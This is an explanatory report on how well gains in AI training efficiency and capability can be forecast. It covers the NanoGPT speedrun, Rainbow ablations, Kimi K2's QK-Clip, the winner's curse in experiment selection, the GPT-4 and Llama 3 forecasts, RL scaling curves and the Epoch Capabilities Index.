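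The contest measures training time rather than training compute. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025 that saved between half a second and four seconds each. Six of them, which account for about a third of the estimated savings, were engineering changes such as faster data loading. The distinction also affects estimates of progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill puts the total speed-up on fixed hardware at 707x, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a cost reduction of about 75x. According to METR, both find that efficiency in FLOP improved by only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

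### Human and agent contributions

In an April note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times as fast. METR used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help grade each idea's originality and trace its source. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas sped up training about 21x, which leaves only about 1.5x for deep ideas and breakthroughs such as Muon. Record 12, one of the largest steps, was mostly a switch to a newly released software library.

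Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6x. These differences partly reflect the order in which the ideas were added. The speedrun began with an old design, so contributors could first add improvements that were already standard elsewhere, and most inventions had to improve a program that already included them. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

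Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a human. METR considers all four real improvements but none deep. The most notable came from the agent Station, which found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because there are only four records and recent human contributions look similar. The records also don't show how much a person directed each agent, how many attempts failed or how much compute they used.

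METR's own agents achieved little in the July experiment. Six different models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. The best results came from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. The apparent gains from their individual changes added up to more, about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% to 1.7% for GPT-5.5. METR found that noise makes the scores recorded during such runs overstate progress, so the shortfall may not mean that the changes interacted negatively. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will also keep changes that were merely lucky. A company that selects its advances by their test results can make the same mistake, and can check for it by repeating the tests.

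Other agents with much larger budgets had already set records in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs on a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer, schedules, starting values and some hyperparameters. The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no dramatic acceleration in public discoveries of this kind, but noted that companies may be making undisclosed ones.

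### What a small fixed scale leaves out

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters. By early 2025 it reached the target loss after training on 730 million tokens, about six per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Because the model size and target loss are fixed, the records cannot show whether a gain depends on scale. The runs also last only a few minutes, so they cannot show whether two methods would remain stable together over months of training.

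Some of the advances work in much larger models. Muon first appeared in the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, adopted it. Jordan expects others to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. He tested the October 2024 version of the program at 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the GPT-2 model of that size on a benchmark of everyday reasoning for $233 instead of $576. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, whereas the small model by then trained 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its own baseline. Some of the combined gain may have disappeared at the larger size, although the two comparisons use different measures of success.

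### Six improvements in one game-playing program

Rainbow, a program from 2017, is an older example of a combination that succeeded. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues at DeepMind describe it in *Rainbow* (2017). They started from DQN, which had learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, and added six improvements that other researchers had mostly studied separately:

- Double Q-learning corrects the program's tendency to overestimate how much reward its actions will bring.
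- Prioritized replay makes it practise more often on past experiences from which it still has much to learn.
- Dueling networks estimate the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each possible action.
- Multi-step learning updates its estimates from the rewards of several consecutive steps instead of one.
- Distributional learning predicts the range of possible future rewards, not just their average.
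- Noisy networks encourage exploration by adding adjustable random noise to the network.

Rainbow combined six improvements to DQN, an earlier game-playing program. Measured relative to a human player's score, the median result over 57 games was 79% for DQN, 164% for the best program with only one of the improvements, and 223% for Rainbow. Rainbow also matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play, whereas DQN had needed 200 million. The six improvements together worked much better than any one of them alone. The scores don't establish whether the gains multiplied, because doubling a score is not the same as halving the compute needed to reach a given score.

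In leave-one-out ablations of Rainbow, removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning reduced the median score considerably, and removing distributional learning also reduced it. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning made little difference, even though double Q-learning alone had raised DQN's score from 79% to 117%. The researchers suspected that double Q-learning was redundant in Rainbow because their version of distributional learning confined predicted rewards to a fixed range, which already prevented most overestimation. A team forecasting Rainbow's performance from double Q-learning's effect on DQN would therefore have expected too much from it, but the Rainbow ablation alone might have led them to conclude that it had never been useful.

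DeepMind could run these tests because each experiment used the full-size program, which a developer of large language models can seldom afford.

### Muon and attention in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI encountered a more dangerous interaction when it scaled up Muon. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token.

In attention, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each token it can attend to. It multiplies the corresponding numbers in the query and each key and adds up the results to get a score, called an attention logit. Tokens with higher scores receive more attention. In Moonshot's experiments, these scores grew out of control more often with Muon than with AdamW, and in a test model with 9 billion active parameters they quickly passed 1,000. When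 scores are that high, almost all the attention goes to a single token, and training can become unstable or fail.

The usual remedy is to normalize every query and key before calculating the score, so neither can grow too large. The speedrun had adopted this method two records after introducing Muon. Kimi K2, however, used multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed summary of each token instead of its full keys. When the finished model generates text, it calculates scores from these summaries without reconstructing the full keys, so it has no full keys to normalize. Another remedy limits the scores after the model calculates them, but the queries and keys can still grow.

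Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, adjusts the parameters that produce the queries and keys. After every training step, it checks the highest score in each attention head, one of the many units that perform the operation in parallel. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks that head's parameters just enough to bring the score back to 100. For example, if the highest score is 400, it halves both the query and the key parameters, which cuts the score to a quarter. All heads share one part of the key, which carries information about position. QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged to avoid affecting other heads, and makes the whole correction in the corresponding part of the query.

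Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with this method and reports no sudden jumps in the loss. The highest scores stayed at the limit of 100 early in the run and fell below it after about 30% of the training steps, without any further adjustment. In a smaller test, a stricter limit of 30 did not make the loss worse. The interaction therefore reduced efficiency only slightly once Moonshot had solved it, but a forecast based only on the separate multipliers of Muon and the attention design would not have included the risk that the run would fail.

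## Why the total can be forecast better than its parts

A company can be unsure about every multiplier on its list and still forecast their product fairly well. Some measurements come out too high and others too low, and over a long list these errors partly cancel. This depends on the errors being independent, meaning that knowing one would not help predict the rest.

### Twenty small advances

In an invented example, a company has twenty advances, each measured at 1.1x the baseline. Natural logarithms simplify the calculation, because multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms. The logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953, and each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.03 on this scale. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a single advance could be worth from 1.04x to 1.17x.

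The twenty logarithms add up to 1.906, which corresponds to a total of about 6.7x. When errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the sum is

0.03 × √20 ≈ 0.134

The 95% range for the total is therefore 1.906 ± 0.263 in natural logarithms, or about 5.2x to 8.8x. Twenty advances have 20 times the logarithmic gain of one but only about 4.5 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation falls from 31% of the gain to 7%.

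The total is easier to forecast only in this relative sense. In absolute terms it is less certain than any of its parts, because a forecast of the total could be off by a factor of 1.3 either way, while a forecast of a single advance could be off by a factor of only 1.06.

### Whether an error of 0.03 is realistic

Small models can come close to this accuracy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 135 million parameters, each trained three times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its data. The ordinary model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) averaged 16.33, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This corresponds to a loss of about 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.0018 for a single run and 0.0026 for the difference between two runs. On the invented curve with E at 1.9 and b at 0.1, the error in the logarithm of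 the multiplier is 0.0026 / (0.1 × 0.89), or about 0.03.

Other runs are much noisier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. At the same point on the curve, a team would need nearly 20 pairs of such runs to reduce the error to 0.03. The less favourable assumptions used earlier for a 1% cut in loss gave an error of about 0.28 from one pair. If the company measured all twenty advances with an error that large, even the total would be very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.6x to 80x.

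Benchmark scores are also noisy. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order. Researchers usually publish error bars that account only for the choice of test questions, not for this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining the same recipe with new seeds changed the results about twice as much as those error bars suggest.

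Forecasts from small models are more accurate when the measure of performance is less noisy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two collections in the same order as models with a billion. The two sizes agreed on 77% of pairs when ranked by average score on 30 benchmarks, and on 84% when ranked by the probability each model gave to the correct answers.

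### Errors that point the same way

A shared error affects many advances in the same direction. If every measurement is too high by the same amount, the error in the sum grows as fast as the gains themselves and never averages out. Each of the last three assumptions in this table puts the example's total below the 95% range of 5.2x to 8.8x:

| Assumption | Sum of logarithms | Total |
|---|---|---|
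| All twenty gains hold in full and multiply | 1.906 | 6.7x |
| Each advance keeps 70% of its logarithmic gain at full scale | 1.334 | 3.8x |
| Each of the 190 pairs interacts by −0.002 | 1.526 | 4.6x |
| Half of each logarithmic gain was luck | 0.953 | 2.6x |

If each advance keeps 70% of its logarithmic gain at full scale, a 1.1x gain becomes 1.07x, a loss slightly smaller than the standard error of one test. Repeating the small runs would not reveal this loss, because they accurately measure the gain in small models. Gains can also be larger at full scale. If every logarithmic gain grew by 30%, the total would be 11.9x.

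Interactions accumulate faster than gains because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of advances. Twenty advances form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the interaction in each pair is −0.002, together they subtract 0.38 from the sum of the logarithms and reduce the total to 4.6x. With the errors in this example, a team would need about 450 sets of four runs to reduce the noise for one pair to 0.002. Forty advances form 780 pairs, and the same average interaction would cut a predicted total of 45x to 9.5x. A company therefore can't assume that a discount estimated on a short list of advances will apply to a longer one.

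A team can also create a shared error if, to save compute, it trains the baseline once and compares all twenty advances with that run. If that run's final loss is unusually high, all twenty advances look better than they are. If the baseline and the new recipe contribute equally to the 0.03 error, the standard error of the total rises from 0.134 to 0.435, and the range widens to between 2.9x and 15.8x. Averaging twenty baseline runs and using that average in every comparison would bring the range back to 5.2x to 8.8x.

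An equal split between shared and separate error variance is plausible. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrites that scored better. Their measurements imply that about 40% to 56% of the error variance was common to all the candidates in a round, which were compared with the same existing instruction on the same test questions.

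Heineman and colleagues report a case in which a combined figure was harder to predict than some of its parts. They used smaller models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark results. The forecast was wrong by 11.3% for an average of six mathematics scores, compared with 7.5% for GSM8K and 1.1% for Minerva MATH. The error for the average fell to 2.3% when they fitted the forecast to the mean of each small model's last few checkpoints (versions saved late in training) instead of the final one.

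### Choosing the apparent winners

Some ideas pass their tests only through luck, so the measured gains of those that pass are too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Its size depends on how much the ideas really differ. Suppose that the true logarithmic gains of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation s, and that each test has a standard error e. The expected true gain of a candidate is then

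measured gain × s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are both 0.03, the fraction is one half. An advance that measures 1.1x is worth about 1.05x on average, and the twenty together are worth exp(0.953), or 2.6x.

This assumption is harsh. It implies that only about one candidate in 80 would measure 1.1x or better, so the company would have had to test about 1,600 ideas to find twenty. If the company tested far fewer, true gains probably vary more than the assumption allows. With s three times as large as e, the fraction is 0.9 and the total is 5.6x. But the average idea may be harmful. If the average true effect is −0.03 and s equals e, the total drops to 1.9x. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a very short instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements.

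Hu and Tang measured the curse directly by also scoring the instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. When the selection used 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the true accuracy. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Companies that test website changes face the same problem when they add up the gains from everything they launched. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, applied a correction like the formula above to Amazon's experiments from 2023. The corrected total was 41% of the simple sum. One product group kept 58% of its apparent gain, while another kept only 20%. These figures are model estimates, since nobody measured the true total, but they suggest that a winner's curse as large as the one in the example is possible in practice.

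Noise shared by all the candidates does not affect which one looks best. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined programs that search automatically for the best machine-learning model. The selection bias grew as the search tried more candidates, but it reached only 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of the amount allowed by a formula that treated all the noise as independent. A bad baseline run therefore adds little to the winner's curse when a team keeps a fixed number of top candidates. It still inflates every measured gain, and it lets weak ideas through if the team accepts every candidate above a fixed threshold.

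### Repeats, shrinkage and bundle tests

The most direct way to remove this bias is to repeat promising experiments with fresh seeds and base the forecast only on the new results. The original result is biased because it was used to decide whether the idea passed, and averaging it with the new one would keep some of that bias. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

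Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute. The experiments at 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, so the researchers ran most configurations once and used three seeds only for the configuration that mattered most to their conclusions. Each repeat is more informative when the baseline and the new recipe share a seed. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), sharing seeds reduced the random spread in the comparison by about 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of runs.

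Rerunning a program with a new seed does not show whether a gain comes from the idea or from one lucky way of programming it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write several independent programs for each of many ideas, using 31 small prediction tasks. The programs chosen for their high scores beat fresh implementations of the same ideas by about 0.4 percentage points. The evidence is thin because, among programs that followed the idea faithfully, one version of the result almost vanished when the researchers left out a single task. If the effect is real, a company that rewrites a method for its main training software could lose some of the gain it measured.

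Shrinkage takes less compute because it needs no new runs. The company multiplies each measured gain by a fraction such as the one in the formula above, after estimating s from its past experiments. If it leaves out the failures, both s and the average effect will be wrong. Hu and Tang estimated the fraction from the spread of the candidates' scores and the noise in them. With 16 test questions, shrinkage cut the average overstatement of the winners' advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6.

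The formula can shrink rare large gains too much, because a bell curve with a small s gives them almost no probability. Under the harsh assumption, it would turn a measured 2x into 1.4x, although a result that far above the noise is very unlikely to be half luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction, developed for experiments at Meta, that becomes weaker as the measured effect grows. With the same two values of 0.03, it leaves 2x almost unchanged and reduces 1.1x to 1.07x. The total for the twenty advances would then be 4.1x, compared with 2.6x under uniform shrinkage. Kessler's simulations show that shrinkage can also produce a worse total than no correction if a company greatly underestimates how much true effects vary.

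A bundle test avoids most of these choices. The team puts all twenty advances into one recipe, trains it at an intermediate size and compares it with the baseline. Goetz-Weiss and Cai, in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, recommend the equivalent for websites, a single randomized experiment that compares users who receive many recent changes with users who receive none. The bundle test has one measurement error instead of twenty, so if that error is also 0.03, a measured total of 6.7x has a range of only 6.3x to 7.1x. The result also includes every interaction at that size, because all the methods run together, and luck in the earlier tests does not affect it if the runs are new. Selection bias returns if the team tries many bundles and reports the best.

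The bundle test cannot show which advances are responsible for a disappointing total. It also measures the total only at the size tested, so the team has to repeat it at several sizes and extend the trend to forecast the full run. Suppose the measured multiplier is 6.7x at 10^20 FLOP and 5.5x at 10^22. If its logarithm keeps falling by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier at 10^25 will be about 4.1x. Measurement error alone gives a range of 3.4x to 4.9x, which is wider in relative terms than the range at either tested size. This range is valid only if the trend stays straight. If the decline stopped at 10^22, the multiplier would remain 5.5x. A new interaction could also make the full run unstable, in which case the result could not be expressed as a multiplier.

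### One large idea instead of twenty small ones

Suppose the company has a single new idea that measures 6.7x. This gain is much easier to measure than any of the small advances, because an error of 0.03 is less than 2% of its logarithm. Luck in the test can hardly explain such a large result, and the idea may change the slope of the scaling curve enough to be visible on the ladder, as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers would have been.

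Extrapolation is riskier for the single idea, however. Suppose that advances keep an average of 70% of their logarithmic gain at full scale, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across advances. For twenty independent advances of 1.1x, the central forecast for the total is 3.8x, with a 95% range of about 3.0x to 4.9x, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. For the single idea, the central forecast is also 3.8x, but the range is 1.2x to 11.7x because there are no other advances to offset a surprise.

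Most real lists probably contain both large and small advances. If one of the twenty advances measured 3x and the rest 1.1x, the large one would account for about 87% of the variance that comes from extrapolation. The company would learn more from testing that advance in a much larger run than from further work on the other nineteen.

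## From training efficiency to what the model can do

If the company's forecast is right and its twenty advances make training 6.7 times as efficient, the company can predict the new model's loss, but it still doesn't know whether the model will be able to repair a large program or check a proof. Predicting such abilities from effective compute requires a second forecast, and the evidence for it is weaker than for predicting loss.

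### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known public test of both forecasts. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this scaling law, without any partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. The prediction was highly accurate.

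Predicting a skill took more care. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed a power law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. Because of the logarithm, an improvement from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as an improvement from 40% to 80% on another. OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

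This calculation can include a problem only if the small models sometimes solve it, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by their difficulty for smaller models. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The forecast therefore covered tasks that small models could already do occasionally, although a company usually cares at least as much about tasks that no small model can do.

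The Hindsight Neglect task shows that extrapolation can get the direction of change wrong. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then has to judge a bet that breaks this pattern, such as a good bet that lost. A model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will answer incorrectly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, which suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

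The small models shared GPT-4's recipe, so OpenAI's forecast resembles a bundle test repeated at several sizes. It is evidence that a company can predict how a complete recipe will perform at a larger scale, but not that multipliers measured one at a time would have led to the same forecast.

### Llama 3's forecast in two steps

Small models often do no better than guessing on a multiple-choice benchmark, which leaves no trend in their accuracy to extrapolate. Meta worked around this when it forecast the performance of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the method:

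1. Meta trained models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured the log-likelihood of the correct answers, meaning the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to them. It fitted a straight line relating this to training compute.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the log-likelihood to accuracy, using both these models and the older, larger Llama 2 models.

The final run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest test run. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the model's actual accuracy.

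The first step extrapolates the likelihood a long way, but the likelihood changes smoothly even while accuracy is at chance. The second step needs much less extrapolation, because the Llama 2 models were already good enough to show how accuracy rises as the likelihood improves. Any company with a few earlier models can use them this way, but it has to assume that an old and a new model with the same likelihood will also have the same accuracy. The assumption worked here even though Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer, but Meta shows the result for only one benchmark.

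### The probability of the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where a predictable likelihood becomes an unpredictable score. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely models' results followed training compute within a family.

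On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer options, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks had similar patterns.

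The wrong answers make accuracy hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is right, but if one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model is wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. In these experiments, the probability of a wrong answer usually rose with that of the correct answer, but it varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct answer.

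Unlike measurement errors, these variations don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated.

Their largest models had 13 billion parameters, and many current tests are not multiple choice. Long tasks are also hard to forecast, because a modest error in the predicted success rate for each step becomes a very large error for the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time.

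### How often the trends hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a model's performance on a task can be predicted from its loss. They used an earlier study in which Gadre and colleagues trained many small models and tested them on 46 tasks. On 18 tasks (39%), performance closely followed a simple function of the loss. As the loss improved, performance on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no trend.

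Even the choice of text for measuring the loss can change the conclusion. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues found that among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better on a conversational question-answering test, but among models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. A new data filter can therefore seem to help or hurt depending on which text the team holds out, which is a problem for anyone forecasting its benefit.

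Lourie and colleagues also compared the first study's results on ten tasks with those of a second group, and showed three tasks on which the trends differed. On a test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in the second study but rose and fell in the first, which had offered fewer answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. A trend did appear in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses.

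That last case is a reason not to read 39% as the general success rate of forecasts. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular over a wider range of models. A company can choose which tasks to forecast, test them on a wide range of models and check each trend before relying on it. But it can't assume a trend exists just because the loss is falling smoothly.

Newer methods have improved on simple extrapolation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. On ARC Challenge, the typical error was between 2 and 13 percentage points, depending on the predictive measure used. The paper also describes recent work in which a two-parameter law predicts accuracy directly from compute. That law works when the smaller models already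 score above chance, a condition similar to OpenAI's restriction to problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

### A curve with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of curve, because its results are usually pass rates, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set and, every 100 steps, had the model try each of them 16 times. The average pass rate followed this curve:

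R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as RL compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, had a ceiling of 0.61, a B of 1.92 and a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours in its standard form. The model therefore makes half of its total gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% by twice that amount and 93% by four times.

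An improvement to the recipe can raise the ceiling or bring the model to the same ceiling sooner. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of about 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also increased C_mid, the compute needed for half the total gain, to 11,272 GPU-hours. If both versions start from a pass rate of 30% (an invented figure), the curves give 58% for the shorter answers and 42% for the longer ones after 8,000 GPU-hours. The longer answers move ahead only after about 35,000 GPU-hours. A team comparing only pass rates at 8,000 GPU-hours would therefore reject the version with the higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues argue that teams should compare fitted ceilings first and speeds second.

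A method that raises the performance ceiling also has no compute multiplier at the scores that matter most, which are those above the baseline's ceiling. If the baseline levels off at 0.610 and the new method reaches 0.63, no amount of extra RL compute would let the baseline catch up. A forecast that converts every advance into effective compute therefore cannot represent this kind of advance.

The model's size also affects the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, and fitted a ceiling of 0.710. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A company therefore can't forecast its pretraining and RL gains separately and then combine them, because a stronger pretrained model changes what RL can achieve.

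### Removing parts of ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues first tested each change on a simpler recipe, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best into ScaleRL. They then reversed seven choices one at a time and trained each reduced recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of the full recipe had given ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise. All seven reduced recipes had ceilings within that margin of the full recipe's.

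This is surprising because some of the changes, including a fix for rounding errors, had raised the ceiling substantially in the earlier tests. In large-scale RL, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its parameters, and rounding makes the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely reduces the mismatch. Adding this fix to the simpler recipe had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference.

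The same happened with the loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes to the model's parameters. ScaleRL uses one called CISPO, which had a much higher ceiling than the older DAPO in the separate tests. Replacing CISPO with DAPO in ScaleRL left the ceiling about the same.

The effects of CISPO and the precision fix probably overlap. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix helps DAPO and similar loss functions by reducing numerical instability. It has less to correct when CISPO is already in use, and DAPO works almost as well as CISPO once the fix is applied. ScaleRL's ceiling of 0.61 is no higher than the one the researchers had fitted for the simpler recipe with the precision fix alone. Adding the ceiling gains from the separate tests would therefore have given much too high a forecast.

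Together, the components made learning faster. With the ceiling held equal, B, the exponent that sets how steeply the curve rises, was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO. If both curves also had the same midpoint, the DAPO version would need 1.16 times as much compute as ScaleRL to reach 90% of the total gain and 1.36 times as much to reach 99%. The size of ScaleRL's advantage therefore depends on scale, even though the ceiling stays the same.

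Khatri and colleagues kept the components that looked redundant. Removing one of them, the precision fix, made the results worse on Scout, so an overlap measured on one model may not exist in another.

### The run of 100,000 GPU-hours

For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours with a larger batch of problems at each step. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely, and a curve fitted to the whole run gives a ceiling of 0.655.

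This is a much easier test than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. It used data from the first half of the same run and extrapolated by a factor of two, while OpenAI used smaller runs and extrapolated by a factor of ten thousand. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% by the end, so the forecast covered only about 5% of the gain. A similar test on Scout extended a curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

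The shape of the curve affected the forecast more than noise in the data did. When the researchers fitted an ordinary power law to the same 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 in both cases.

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questioned how useful the ceiling is in practice, since most RL runs end long before the curve flattens. A simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits the data about equally well. In mathematics, both laws made reliable predictions up to about twice the compute of the runs they were fitted to, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. With enough compute, their predictions must diverge, because the simpler law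 eventually predicts scores above 100%.

Public RL forecasts therefore cover a two- or threefold increase in compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two of its early reasoning models. A recipe may also stop working over such a range. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the simpler recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, although a curve fitted to the earlier results would have continued upwards. At that point, the length limit was cutting off more than a tenth of the model's answers.

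Even a correct RL forecast may apply only to problems like those in training. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the test problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Forecasters can rely less on any one benchmark by combining many. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in averages over dozens of tasks than in single tasks. But a simple average requires testing every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right.

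The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. It uses the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

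The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way. For example, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

The models within each of Meta's Llama families differ mainly in compute, so they also allow a rough conversion from effective compute to ECI. The table combines Epoch AI's scores with the usual estimate of training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

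| Family | Models compared | Ratio of compute | Difference in ECI | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B and 65B | about 14x | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | about 10x | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 405B | about 53x | 13.6 | 8 |

A tenfold increase in effective compute would then be worth between 8 and 15 ECI points. The middle value of 12 is consistent with other estimates. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If a tenfold increase is worth 12 points, effective compute has grown about 15x a year, the same figure Redwood Research uses for overall progress. The growth would be about 56x a year at 8 points and about 9x at 15 points.

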